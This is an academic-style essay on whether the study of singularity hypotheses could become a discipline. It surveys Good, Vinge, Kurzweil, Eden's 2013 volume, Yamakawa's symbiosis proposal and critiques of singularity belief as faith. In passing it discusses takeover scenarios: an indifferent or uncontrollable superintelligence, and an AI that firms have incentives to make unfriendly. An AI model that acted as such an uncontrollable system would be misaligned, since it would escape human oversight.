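# Singularity studies as an academic discipline and the standards it would have to meet

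## What the singularity hypotheses say and what an academic discipline is

A singularity hypothesis is a claim that accelerating technology will lead to a sharp break in human history, usually through greater-than-human intelligence. Mathematicians, computer scientists, novelists and inventors have made such claims since the 1950s. Singularity studies is the proposed academic discipline that would examine them. Eden, Moor and colleagues hoped their essay collection, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), would help it grow. Whether it can grow depends on what makes an inquiry a discipline and on what the hypotheses claim, which is less settled than their shared name suggests.

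### Origins of the idea

The word "singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician about ever faster technical progress. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The wording comes from Ulam's report of the conversation, though later writers, including Eden and colleagues, attribute it directly to von Neumann.

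The statistician Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that it could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and expected it between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in a 2005 book that the singularity would occur in 2045. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and described the singularity as a merger in which people extend their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud.

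These four accounts differ. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, without superhuman intellect. In Good's account, machines leave people far behind, but in Kurzweil's, people keep up by becoming part machine.

### Definitions

When Eden and colleagues prepared their volume, they found that accounts of the singularity disagreed about its cause, timescale and consequences, and even about whether it would be an event or a period. The editors conceded that so little agreement on basic questions casts doubt on whether the notion is coherent. They therefore built a definition from what the accounts share, acceleration and discontinuity.

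Acceleration means that some quantity, such as computations per second per dollar or the output of an economy, grows at a rising rate. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) distinguishes absolute from relative growth. A quantity that doubles every two years accelerates in absolute terms, since it adds more units each year, but not in relative terms, since its percentage growth stays constant.

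Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which takes a few hours in some accounts and decades in others. In this sense, "singularity" is a metaphor taken from black holes. Just as outside observers cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which not even light can escape, people today supposedly cannot foresee what would happen after much greater minds arrived.

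The two conditions, which the editors used to decide which manuscripts were about a singularity at all, set a fairly low bar. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, added a third, superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. A footnote explains that superintelligence was implicit in the earlier definition, but stating it changes what qualifies. Von Neumann's remark, if Vinge reads it correctly, meets the 2013 definition but not the 2016 one. The same is true of Alvin and Heidi Toffler's forecast in *Future Shock* (1970), which describes plenty of acceleration and a discontinuity but no superhuman mind. The discontinuity is the move to a knowledge-based society, presented as the second great divide in human history.

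Other writers define the singularity differently. The philosopher Thorstad takes the growing quantity to be the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and sets aside weaker claims about AI and economic growth. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. (If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.) Chalmers prefers to use the term for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite, as a core sense between the two.

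*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", some of which conflict. Under one, the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite on a definite date, an idea that Sandberg thinks few if any people find plausible. Under another, the singularity is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. Evidence of a slowdown would count against the first meaning and in favour of the second. Anyone testing a singularity hypothesis therefore has to ask its defender which meaning they intend.

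### Two scenarios under one word

Even when defined in terms of superintelligence, "singularity" covers two different futures. In one, software becomes more intelligent than any person and keeps improving. In the other, people become superintelligent through genetic engineering, close links between brains and computers, or "uploading", which means running a detailed emulation of a particular human brain on a computer. Eden complains that journalists confuse the two. The confusion matters for public debate because writers usually present the artificial kind as a threat to human existence and the human kind as an escape from disease, ageing and hunger.

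The distinction between enhancing humans and building artificial intelligence also matters for research. In a chapter for the volume that Eden and colleagues edited, the biologist Dennis Bray examined the biochemistry of the brain and concluded that a working emulation may require much more than a model of its neurons and synapses. If the chemistry inside each cell proves too intricate to copy this century, nobody will upload a mind in that time, which rules out one way of enhancing humans. But this would not affect the prospects of programs that learn from data without copying a brain. Developers trained GPT-4 and Gemini, two language models that Kurzweil cites as signs of progress, on enormous quantities of data without having to map a human brain.

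The two scenarios are connected in one respect, because Chalmers uses brain emulation to argue that human-level AI will arrive. Bray's conclusion weakens that argument, but it does not apply to AI that engineers build in some other way.

### The Argument from Acceleration

The best-known case for a singularity is an extrapolation. Eden and colleagues call it the Argument from Acceleration and set it out in four steps. Two of them are empirical, one is partly so, and the last is an inference:

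1. The history of technology shows that progress has been accelerating for a long time. (Empirical: a claim about the past.)
2. There are good reasons to expect the acceleration to go on for at least several more decades. (Empirical: a forecast.)
3. If it does go on, technology will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies. (Partly empirical: a prediction about causes and effects, mixed with a judgement about what counts as radical.)
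4. So this transformation will probably happen. (An inference from the other steps, with no evidence of its own.)

The historical claim cannot be checked without a measure. Kurzweil favours computing power per dollar, and calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2005. That figure covers only computers. Whether technology as a whole has accelerated is harder to establish, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

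Critics mostly dispute the forecast. In the same volume, the futurist Theodore Modis argues that technologies grow along S-shaped curves, which eventually level off. The early part of an S-curve closely resembles an exponential curve, so past growth cannot easily settle the dispute.

The claim about radical transformation is harder to classify. Economists can study what cheap computing does to wages or output, but whether the result amounts to a break in history is partly a matter of judgement. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and, on Eden's reading, the arrival of superintelligence, but denies that this step would matter more than earlier leaps in cosmic complexity. It is hard to think of a measurement that would settle his disagreement with Kurzweil.

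The choice of date involves the same kind of judgement. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 book, Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He chooses the mid-2040s because the computing capacity produced each year would by then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. Extrapolating a trend can produce that figure but cannot show that a billion is the right threshold.

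Each premise can be likely without the argument making its conclusion likely. Someone might give a 70 per cent chance to continued acceleration, and a 70 per cent chance to radical transformation if acceleration continues. Multiplying the two gives a 49 per cent chance that both happen.

Refuting the Argument from Acceleration would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's argument does not depend on a trend, only on a machine that can design machines well enough. Chalmers restates it in three steps: people build AI of human level, which leads to AI more intelligent than any human, which leads to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defend an intelligence explosion in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, state explicitly that they do not assume that progress in AI will speed up or that Moore's law, the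 regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will hold. Showing that computing has hit a plateau would therefore answer Kurzweil's argument but not theirs.

### Topics, fields, disciplines and pre-disciplines

An academic discipline is an organised body of inquiry with shared questions and methods, and with institutions that train, publish and certify its members. Hammarfelt, in an encyclopedia article on the concept, treats disciplines as both intellectual and social. Krishnan (2009), in *What are Academic Disciplines?*, lists six characteristics. Five are intellectual: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge about it, theories that organise that knowledge, a technical language, and methods suited to the object. The other is institutional and consists of university courses, departments and professional associations.

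*Interdisciplinary aspects of Knowledge Organization* quotes the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein on how the social sciences acquired their institutions between 1850 and 1945. Universities founded chairs, then departments that awarded degrees, while scholars started specialised journals and formed national and later international associations.

Most subjects of study never go through all this. A topic is something people can investigate. Traffic jams are a topic, and a physicist can model them as a flow or an economist can work out what they cost without joining a research community. A research field is a community of people who study the same subject and read one another's results, though most hold degrees in something else. Sleep research is a field whose members trained as neurologists, psychologists or lung specialists. Geology is a discipline. Students take degrees in it from departments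 of geologists, who agree on how to date a rock and use those shared methods to referee one another's papers.

In a pre-discipline, people study a common subject but have not yet agreed on definitions, methods or tests. Weather forecasting was a pre-discipline when sailors, farmers and almanac-makers each trusted their own signs, such as a red sky or an aching knee, and had no common way of counting who had been right. A department and a journal would not have made the almanac-makers meteorologists, because they would still have lacked shared methods. Sleep researchers, by contrast, already share methods and could fill a department if a university paid for one.

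Not every successful inquiry becomes a discipline. *Disciplines, specialties, professions and discourses in knowledge organization (KO)* cites a definition from the sociology of science in which a discipline is "a cluster of specialties". A new body of work can join such a cluster as another specialty and succeed there.

Research on the singularity began with very little of the social structure of a discipline. Chalmers observed in 2010 that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and the workshops of an independent institute. Its intellectual development was no further along in 2013, when the first question Eden and colleagues asked their contributors was what the hypothesis is and what exactly it claims. Researchers in an established discipline such as geology already agree on what they study. By these criteria, singularity research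 was at most a pre-discipline, which may mature, split up among neighbouring disciplines or come to nothing.

### The question in dispute

Scholars disagree about whether the study of singularity hypotheses can and should become its own discipline. Supporters think the hypotheses can be restated so that evidence could refute them, and that a rigorous discipline can be built on these restated versions. Others consider the subject faith or pseudoscience, and hold that creating professorships and journals would not make it a science. A third group accepts that the subject raises real questions but would leave them to economists, computer scientists, philosophers and other specialists in established fields.

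## The case for founding singularity studies as a discipline

Supporters of a new discipline start with the stakes. Chalmers argued in his 2010 paper that an intelligence explosion would be among the most important events in the planet's history, since it might end disease and poverty or destroy the human race. He thought even a small chance of such an event justified studying what forms it could take and whether people could influence the outcome. He also expected philosophers to gain from the subject, because it gives old puzzles a practical form. For example, someone deciding whether to upload their mind needs to know whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Chalmers suspected that academics had avoided the idea because it seemed speculative, and he regretted that.

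This argument supports studying the subject, but philosophers or economists can do that without founding a discipline. The case for a discipline rests on how badly the discussion was going. Eden recalled in his 2016 report that by 2009 it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. The questions also span existing fields. Whether machines could improve themselves at a rising pace depends partly on computer science and partly on the economics of research, and a specialist in one tends to take the other on trust. A discipline would give these specialists common definitions and tests, and would make it somebody's job to fit their answers together.

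### Two conference tracks and a book

Amnon Eden, then a computer scientist at the University of Essex, first tried to move the discussion into universities through the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. He chaired its "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies" track in Barcelona in 2009 and in Munich in 2010.

His invitation for Barcelona, which appears on the web as Lifeboat Foundation's *Call for Papers*, listed eight topics. Two of them concerned the "Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil's thesis that evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds up as it goes. In the call for Munich, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, Eden (2010) asked for "systematic attempts at understanding the likelihood and nature of these projections". He dropped Kurzweil's law from the topics and asked for papers on the claims and evidence for acceleration,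 which allowed authors to argue that the evidence was poor. He also asked for critical analysis of both past and future forecasts.

Some participants saw the track as a means to a further end. Carl Shulman, who had spoken at Barcelona, encouraged readers of the web forum LessWrong to submit work. He wrote in *Singularity call for papers* that good papers could "legitimate and cultivate the field" and so reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, but that poor papers could do the opposite.

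The tracks were a weak test of the subject because they attracted people who already took it seriously. Speakers discussed methods for estimating risk and compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War, but according to Eden, none argued that the risks of AI should be ignored. The organisers concluded that a proper debate on the merits had not yet taken place, so in 2010 they called for essays from experts with opposing views. They later recruited known critics of each essay to write a short reply.

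The resulting volume, edited by Eden and colleagues, has nineteen essays after its introduction, and seventeen of them have at least one printed reply. Hanson, an economist, answers Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil answers Modis, and Modis answers Chaisson, a fellow sceptic. Six chapters make up a part headed "Skepticism", and two of them treat belief in the singularity as a kind of faith. The replies are the best evidence that the editors wanted to examine the idea rather than promote it. Journal referees also raise objections, but usually in private, so readers cannot judge whether the author met them. However, the format allowed only one round of replies, and no author had to concede a point or respond, so most disagreements remained unresolved.

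### What the editors demanded of the hypothesis

Eden and colleagues wrote that rigorous inquiry must turn any version of the singularity hypothesis into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture" before scientists can adopt it. A conjecture is coherent if its terms keep one meaning and its parts do not contradict each other, and falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it.

"Technology is accelerating towards a singularity" fails on both counts. It could be restated as a prediction that before 2045 an AI system will design a more capable successor without human help, and that each of the next five generations will take less time than the one before. This would be proved wrong if 2045 arrived without such a system, or if the fourth generation took longer than the third. The prediction still needs a measure of "more capable", but that gap is now easy to see.

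A prediction of the singularity needs a description of what should be different once it arrives, as well as a formula and a date. The editors credit the American writer Henry Adams with probably the first formula for the acceleration of technological change, in a 1904 essay that measured progress by society's coal consumption. He put the singularity at about 2025. That year has passed, and although anyone can compare his formula with the coal statistics, no one can decide whether his singularity arrived on time without a description of what should have changed by now.

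Two features of singularity hypotheses make the demand hard to meet. The first is that many are conditional. The claim that an explosion will follow once machines can design better machines cannot be proved false until such machines exist. To test it earlier, researchers have to derive a prediction about something that would happen sooner, such as a growing share of AI research done by machines. The second is the event horizon. If a hypothesis includes the claim that nobody can foresee what happens after a singularity, no prediction about the aftermath can count for or against it. Eden seems to have noticed this problem early, since in the 2009 call he described the suggestion of a barrier to understanding as unfortunate. Defenders of such a hypothesis have to either limit their testable claims to the approach to a singularity or give up the strict version of the horizon.

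### The fifteen questions

The editors turned their demand into questions for contributors. Eden (2010) had already posed five at Munich, all about what the hypothesis claims and what evidence bears on it. The volume added ten more. The full set falls into four kinds:

| Kind | What the editors asked |
|---|---|
| Definition | What exactly does the hypothesis claim? Is a singularity a sudden break or a long process? When does machine intelligence count as equal to human intelligence? Can there be several singularities, or one in a single domain such as chess? |
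| Evidence | What could refute or corroborate the claim? What in economics or the history of technology points to a singularity by 2050? What is accelerating, and by what measure? Is Moore's law on a par with the laws of thermodynamics? Is machine intelligence rising? Is human intelligence? |
| Mechanism | Which milestones would come first? What conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion, and how likely is one? What would a working emulation of a human brain require? |
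| Consequence | What would a singularity do to politics, warfare, religion and the rest of society? What does it mean to say that technological evolution will replace biological evolution, and how far would enhanced humans differ from people today? |

A good definition of a singularity would let two people classify the same cases in the same way. Shogi, or Japanese chess, is a useful test case. Programs now beat every human player, so shogi has already had its singularity if being overtaken is enough. But *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises a 2025 talk in which the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara observed that professionals now train with the programs, and that one professional, Sota Fujii, has brought the game more attention than ever. If a singularity also requires a break in the human activity, shogi has not had one.

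An answer about evidence would include a quantity, a source of figures and a result that would count against the claim. The Tofflers came close in 1970, when they wrote that the output of advanced societies doubled every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking. Doubling in fifteen years means growth of about 4.7 per cent a year, so decades of slower growth would refute this claim. Their other evidence, such as the growing diversity of lifestyles, is much harder to measure.

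Answering questions of mechanism requires a model. Suppose an AI system improves itself by 10 points on some scale of ability, then by 5, then by 2.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Progress slows toward a halt, and the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many rounds follow. If the gains instead run 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, the total grows without limit, and growth is explosive provided that the rounds do not take ever longer. Researchers would have to explain which pattern to expect, and why improvements in the system's ability to design should or should not outpace the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

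James Miller's chapter on business incentives is an example of how to answer a question about a singularity's consequences. As the editors summarise it, economic competition might produce a superintelligence that destroys the value of money, and a firm close to building one would face incentives to make it unfriendly, that is, indifferent or hostile to human welfare. Economists can check this reasoning about incentives before any firm is in that position, whereas they cannot check an answer to a question as broad as what a singularity would do to religion.

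The list omits at least one question, which is whether the necessary kind of self-improvement might be provably impossible. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regretted that nobody had asked it, in an endorsement on Springer's page for the book by Eden and colleagues. He had in mind the proof about the halting problem, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A comparable proof about self-improvement would settle a question of mechanism without forecasting, though de Grey allowed that it might be too early to say much about it.

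### Wood's prediction

The boldest statement of the case came from a reviewer, David Wood, who chaired London Futurists and had co-founded the smartphone software maker Symbian. In *Review by David Wood*, Wood (2013) described the volume as a sign of "the impending birth of a rigorous new field of studies". He compared this to the emergence of astronomy from the "murkiness and wishful thinking" of astrology, and of chemistry from alchemy. He expected singularity studies to emerge in the same way, "though with much greater speed", from a range of "semi-disciplines and pre-disciplines" in which murkiness and wishful thinking still prevailed.

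Wood named three of these precursors: Populist Singularitarianism, Narrow AI specialism and AGI Denialism. He did not define them, but the names are fairly clear. The first is popular enthusiasm for a coming singularity. The second is the outlook of researchers who build programs for single tasks and don't consider anything broader. The third is the belief that artificial general intelligence, a machine as versatile as a person, is impossible or not worth discussing. Populists and denialists both assume an answer, while specialists set the question aside. Wood thought the populists might overstate their claims but that their underlying arguments were strong enough to deserve careful review.

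In 2013, Wood wrote that "the field is not yet born" because "there is too much dissent over fundamentals". Contributors often seemed to miss one another's main points, and he often disagreed with them. Still, he thought the essays could begin a serious classification of issues and risks. He expected other writers to cite them often as the field grew, and the public to take more interest as it realised that "giant alien minds" might soon be at work on Earth.

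Wood's review is an endorsement and should be weighed as one. The book's own blog carried it in full, and Springer displays a shortened version on its sales page for the volume, which Eden and colleagues edited. Springer's version keeps the "impending birth" but drops the analogy with astronomy and chemistry and the sentence saying the field is not yet born. Wood also gives no reason to expect singularity studies to develop faster than those sciences did. A supporter could point out that universities, journals and statistical methods already exist, whereas early astronomers and chemists had to work without most of them. Historians would have to judge whether astronomy and chemistry developed as Wood suggests.

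In a second endorsement on the book's blog, *Review by Marcin Miłkowski*, Miłkowski (2013) of the Polish Academy of Sciences claimed much less. He called "singularity" a buzzword whose precise meaning is hard to grasp. He wrote that the volume might be a first step towards "empirically-driven models" of how plausible the scenarios are, but that nobody can build a theory before discussing the assumptions. He made no prediction about a discipline. His review is the more accurate description of what the volume achieved, since it sorted out assumptions but did not build the models.

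### Eden's conclusions in 2016

Three years after the book appeared, Eden reviewed what he and his colleagues had learned. He wrote for policy makers on behalf of a small think tank, the Sapience Project, and paid for the research himself. He tightened the definition to include superintelligence and distinguished scientific hypotheses from what he called "pulp" singularities.

Pulp singularities come from films such as *The Terminator*, in which a hostile superintelligence sends robots to gun people down, and *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden complained that critics often attack these plots and think they have refuted the researchers. According to Eden, nearly all serious accounts reject the idea that machines would spontaneously develop malice, and the danger they describe is indifference. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without wishing to exterminate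 it, and a superintelligence with other goals might treat humans the same way.

Eden's distinction clears up a real confusion, but it depends on whether the machine has believable motives, whereas the editors asked in 2013 whether a claim could be refuted. A hypothesis can therefore meet Eden's standard and still fail the editors', since a story about an indifferent superintelligence can be just as untestable as one about a malevolent superintelligence.

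Eden reported little progress on measuring intelligence, and listed as an open question whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. The best candidate for a measure was "universal intelligence", a metric by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores any agent, human, animal or artificial, by how well it solves problems across environments. It weights the problems by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can generate a given description. No general method can compute that length, and Eden noted that researchers had yet to test whether the metric was usable in practice. Without a measure, the editors' question about rising machine intelligence could not be answered in the way they had asked.

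Eden also concluded that the debate had "barely begun", which seems inconsistent with the rapid growth Wood had expected, at least over those three years. Although Eden had spent years trying to bring the subject into universities, he ended by saying that society should not leave it to "academics & experts", among others. He wanted an informed public debate, and he did not ask for a discipline, though one might help with that debate.

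### Later attempts to found a field

Since then the name "singularity studies" has had its most visible revival in Japan. The information scientist Kento Sasano founded the Japan Society of Singularity Studies in 2024 and became its president. That autumn the society posted the preface to a textbook and a first introductory lesson on a blogging site. These posts show an intention to teach the subject, but they are not research findings, and they do not establish that the society referees papers, runs an accredited course or has a substantial membership. Sasano also uses the word "singularity" differently from Eden. In a 2025 essay he argued that the singularity had already arrived, because AI had become widespread enough to shape society's flow of information. That definition does not require a superintelligence, and it makes most of the fifteen questions pointless.

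Claims that Oxford, Stanford and Keio universities have dedicated programmes in singularity studies warrant caution unless they include the name of a degree or department. Sasano holds a research post at a Keio institute, but that does not show that Keio has a programme. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, studied superintelligence as one global risk among several.

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, made a more developed proposal. *Editors' Introduction to "Singularity Age"* (Yamakawa, Wagatsuma and Yoshida, 2013) had already presented a feature on "coevolution with superhuman intelligence" in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, in the same year as the Springer volume. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) described Post-Singularity Symbiosis as an academic discipline that would study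 how humanity can survive, and keep as many of its values as possible, in a world dominated by a superintelligence it cannot control.

Yamakawa divided the work into three areas: analysing how a superintelligence might form its goals, looking for ways to guide it, and helping humans adapt. Some of his proposals are ordinary research, such as simulating many interacting artificial agents to see whether altruism develops among them. Others are closer to strategy, such as deceiving a superintelligence about how many off-switches humanity has.

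The proposal soon acquired some features of an academic field. In the call for papers *PSS 2025*, Yamakawa (2024) announced a workshop for March 2025 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a major meeting in the subject. Papers could run to eight pages and would undergo single-blind review, in which referees know who the authors are but remain anonymous themselves. Yamakawa argued that if the chance of human survival were only 1 per cent, raising it to 10 per cent would be a tenfold improvement. Both figures are hypothetical, and he offered no evidence that the research could have such an effect.

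Post-Singularity Symbiosis has a deeper limitation as a basis for singularity studies, because it assumes much of what the editors of 2013 wanted to test. Yamakawa treats the arrival of an uncontrollable superintelligence as highly probable, while allowing that it may take more than a century, that humanity may halt it, or that someone may find a way to control it. He concedes that in those cases the results might never be used. Engineers reasonably prepare for earthquakes that may not happen, but they can rely on seismologists for the probabilities. Yamakawa's discipline would need somebody else to estimate the probability of an uncontrollable superintelligence, and singularity studies was supposed to do that work.

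The proposal also partly became a campaign. In June 2025 Yamakawa published an "Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto" and invited people to sign it. At a meeting in Tokyo the following month, according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he and two other speakers discussed why support had been slow to spread. They mentioned religious tradition, instinctive fear and the position of people who work for AI companies, and acknowledged that anyone who expects a very fast intelligence explosion will find symbiosis unrealistic. Collecting signatures cannot resolve that last objection, because it is a disagreement about mechanism, of the kind the editors' questions were meant to settle.

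By the next annual conference, in Singapore in January 2026, Yamakawa was using a different name for his work, and part of the proposed discipline had in effect joined an existing one. *Machine Ethics*, edited by Slavkovik, Yamakawa and colleagues (2026), is the proceedings of a workshop on how to make machines behave morally, which researchers have studied for some twenty years. The organisers wanted to connect formal methods, which use mathematics to verify that a system follows given rules, with the newer idea that AI systems might develop ethical behaviour through interaction. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* records that they received 23 papers. One of the co-editors, Taichiro Endo, had spoken at the symbiosis workshop the year before.

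Other researchers have met to discuss related questions without using the word "singularity" either. In July 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop on what a stable civilisation might look like after artificial general intelligence, a subject they called "post-AGI". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he wanted to ground speculation in evidence, which is close to what Eden had asked for in Munich.

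## The case that singularity claims are faith or pseudoscience

Founding a discipline makes sense only if evidence can bear on its subject, and some critics doubt that it can bear on the singularity. They make two charges that are easily confused. One is that believers hold their view on faith, without adequate evidence. The other is that their claims are pseudoscience, which looks scientific but can't be scientifically tested. Proving the first charge would not prove the second, because a gambler can have blind faith that a horse will win even though the race will test that belief within minutes.

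### Proudfoot on life after death as software

The philosopher Proudfoot (2013) applies the charge of faith to the promise of immortality in *Software Immortals*, a chapter of the volume that Eden and colleagues edited. Writers such as Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler expect people to live on as computer files. Proudfoot calls this outlook "techno-supernaturalism" because its parts match those of older religions. A program replaces the soul, and a simulation of a dead person replaces resurrection. Moravec imagines superintelligent archaeologists who bring back the dead on a large scale.

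Her main argument concerns personal identity. Uploading gives people immortality only if the file is the same person as the one who died. Kurzweil's theory of why it would be, which he calls patternism, holds that a person is a pattern of information, so whatever carries the pattern is that person. Proudfoot shows where this leads:

1. Engineers copy Anna's pattern and, after her death, run two copies, one on the web and one in a robot near a distant star.
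2. According to patternism, Anna is the web copy, and Anna is also the robot.
3. Two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other, so the web copy and the robot are one person.
4. But they are in different places and have different experiences, so they seem to be two people.

A rule against making second copies would not remove the contradiction, which follows from what patternism allows in principle. Moravec also wants spare copies as insurance against accidents. Proudfoot tries to resolve the contradiction for the patternists with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. It might be half true that Anna is the robot and half true that she is the web copy, yet wholly false that the copies are one person. This removes the contradiction, but what it means for an identity to be half true would still need explaining. The proposal also faces a well-known objection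 from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If the robot is only indeterminately Anna, it differs from Anna, who is determinately herself, and things that differ cannot be identical.

Holding a theory with problems like these is not in itself faith. Proudfoot bases that charge on how Kurzweil responds to them. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him, which implies that patternism is false, but he keeps it as his "personal philosophy". He would also accept an upload as conscious if it seemed conscious, although he thinks no objective test can detect consciousness. Proudfoot's description of Kurzweil seems fair. Scientists do sometimes keep a theory that conflicts with the evidence, as astronomers did for decades after they found that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, but Newton's theory had many successful predictions in its favour and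 patternism has none.

In a printed reply, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen accepts the parallel with religion and thinks religion directly inspired the technological version. He rejects the argument about identity as "analytic nitpicking" because, in his view, the rules of logical identity do not apply to persons, who change almost completely between childhood and middle age. He argues that continuity makes someone the same person, and that a simulation built decades after a death breaks it. He therefore agrees with Proudfoot about resurrection by simulation. But he thinks replacing parts of a living body with electronics, one at a time, might preserve continuity, which leaves open another technological route to immortality.

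The dispute over identity has no bearing on an intelligence explosion, since a machine that designs better machines need not continue any person's identity. Both writers also raise doubts about superintelligent machines. Proudfoot points out that Gordon Moore's projections concerned chips and give no reason to expect machine thinking to speed up at the same rate. She cites several critics of Kurzweil's forecasts and notes that Moore himself says the singularity will never occur. Heylighen objects to the idea of a superintelligence without a body because he considers the ability to sense and act on the world part of intelligence. Proudfoot's point about chips weakens extrapolations from hardware, but not Good's argument, which does not rely on a trend.

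Proudfoot also says in a footnote that explaining the singularity hypothesis as a therapy for the fear of death does not falsify it. Her argument about identity is a serious obstacle to the scenario in which people escape death by becoming software, but it does not apply to the purely artificial scenario.

### The fideism argument

The artificial scenario is the target of Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2013), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe something despite having little or no evidence for it. The authors grade evidence on a scale taken from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. At its midpoint a claim is "counterbalanced", which means that a rational person would bet neither for it nor against it. Above the midpoint, claims are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident or certain. With this scale their argument runs as follows:

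1. The arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people would be a weighty event, unseen so far and remote in time, like the miracles in the Christian creeds.
2. There are only three ways to believe in such an event. Empiricists rely on direct perception, rationalists on a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable, and fideists on neither.
3. Nobody has perceived such a machine, so believers are not empiricists.
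4. The main serious argument for the event is Good's, in Chalmers's three-step version, which runs from human-level AI to superintelligence.
5. That argument is valid, but its premises are not all at least probable.
6. Believers are therefore not rationalists either, which leaves fideism.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise. The paper suggests that human minds may process information in ways that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can match. If so, engineers who build ordinary computers will never reach human-level intelligence. The paper also cites the record of AI up to 2012, when a bright toddler could hold a better conversation than any machine and no program could solve the exercises in an introductory programming course. It further objects that believers never explain how greater-than-human intelligence differs from human intelligence. Speed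 alone is not enough, it argues, because there is a known procedure for playing perfect chess, and aliens with hardware fast enough to run it would not thereby be more intelligent than people.

In his reply, Vinge denies the second premise. He thinks pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that experiments on future technology are rarely possible. He argues that planners should instead prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that favour one over another. He happily admits that some of the people involved will be fideists, since cautious entrepreneurs would produce fewer inventions. He also disputes part of the fifth premise by describing the difference that is supposedly missing. A program that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, would become what he calls weakly superhuman if it ran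 much faster.

In the other reply, Michael Anissimov denies the fifth premise by attacking the idea that minds can do more than Turing machines. He argues that cognitive scientists broadly accept that intelligence is a bundle of algorithms, and that a Turing machine can run any algorithm according to the Church-Turing thesis. But the thesis does not establish that the mind consists of algorithms, and Bringsjord and his co-authors question whether it does. Anissimov's case therefore rests on majority opinion among cognitive scientists. That is decent evidence, but he does not answer the complaint about AI's poor record.

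Vinge's objection to the three-way division is weaker than it looks. A seismologist who expects a large earthquake in California within a century relies on records of past earthquakes, and can use this evidence as a probable premise in an argument. Evidence from experience can therefore fall under rationalism. The standard is rather lenient, because three premises can each be probable without making the conclusion probable.

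The argument therefore depends on the fifth premise, and the evidence for that premise has weakened. Language models now converse fluently and write the programs that students write in introductory courses. Their success at these tasks must count as evidence for human-level AI if failure counted as evidence against it in 2012. It mainly supports the first step of Chalmers's argument, the arrival of human-level AI, since a machine that programs well may still be unable to design a more intelligent successor.

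The complaint about the missing difference has lasted better, because "more intelligent than a human" is still a vague phrase. But Bringsjord and his co-authors set a very demanding standard for an answer: believers must state the difference in terms of the functions, or rules for turning inputs into outputs, that each kind of machine can compute. Few achievements could meet that standard, since all general-purpose computers can compute the same functions if they have enough time and memory. A sceptic who demands this much therefore holds a position almost as hard to test as the believer's. Bringsjord and his co-authors expected computers soon to coordinate every vehicle on the planet, and dismissed this in advance as fast processing, whereas Vinge remarks that people tend to call a milestone trivial only after a machine has passed it.

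"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" argues that nobody in 2012 was entitled to expect the singularity. It grants that people who believe in it on faith may turn out to be right.

### Comparisons with millenarian religion

Millenarian believers expect the world to be transformed soon and completely, usually in a way that saves the faithful. Scholars of religion have found much of this pattern in writing about the singularity. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people who feel alienated from the present world await a new one where they will live in purified bodies.

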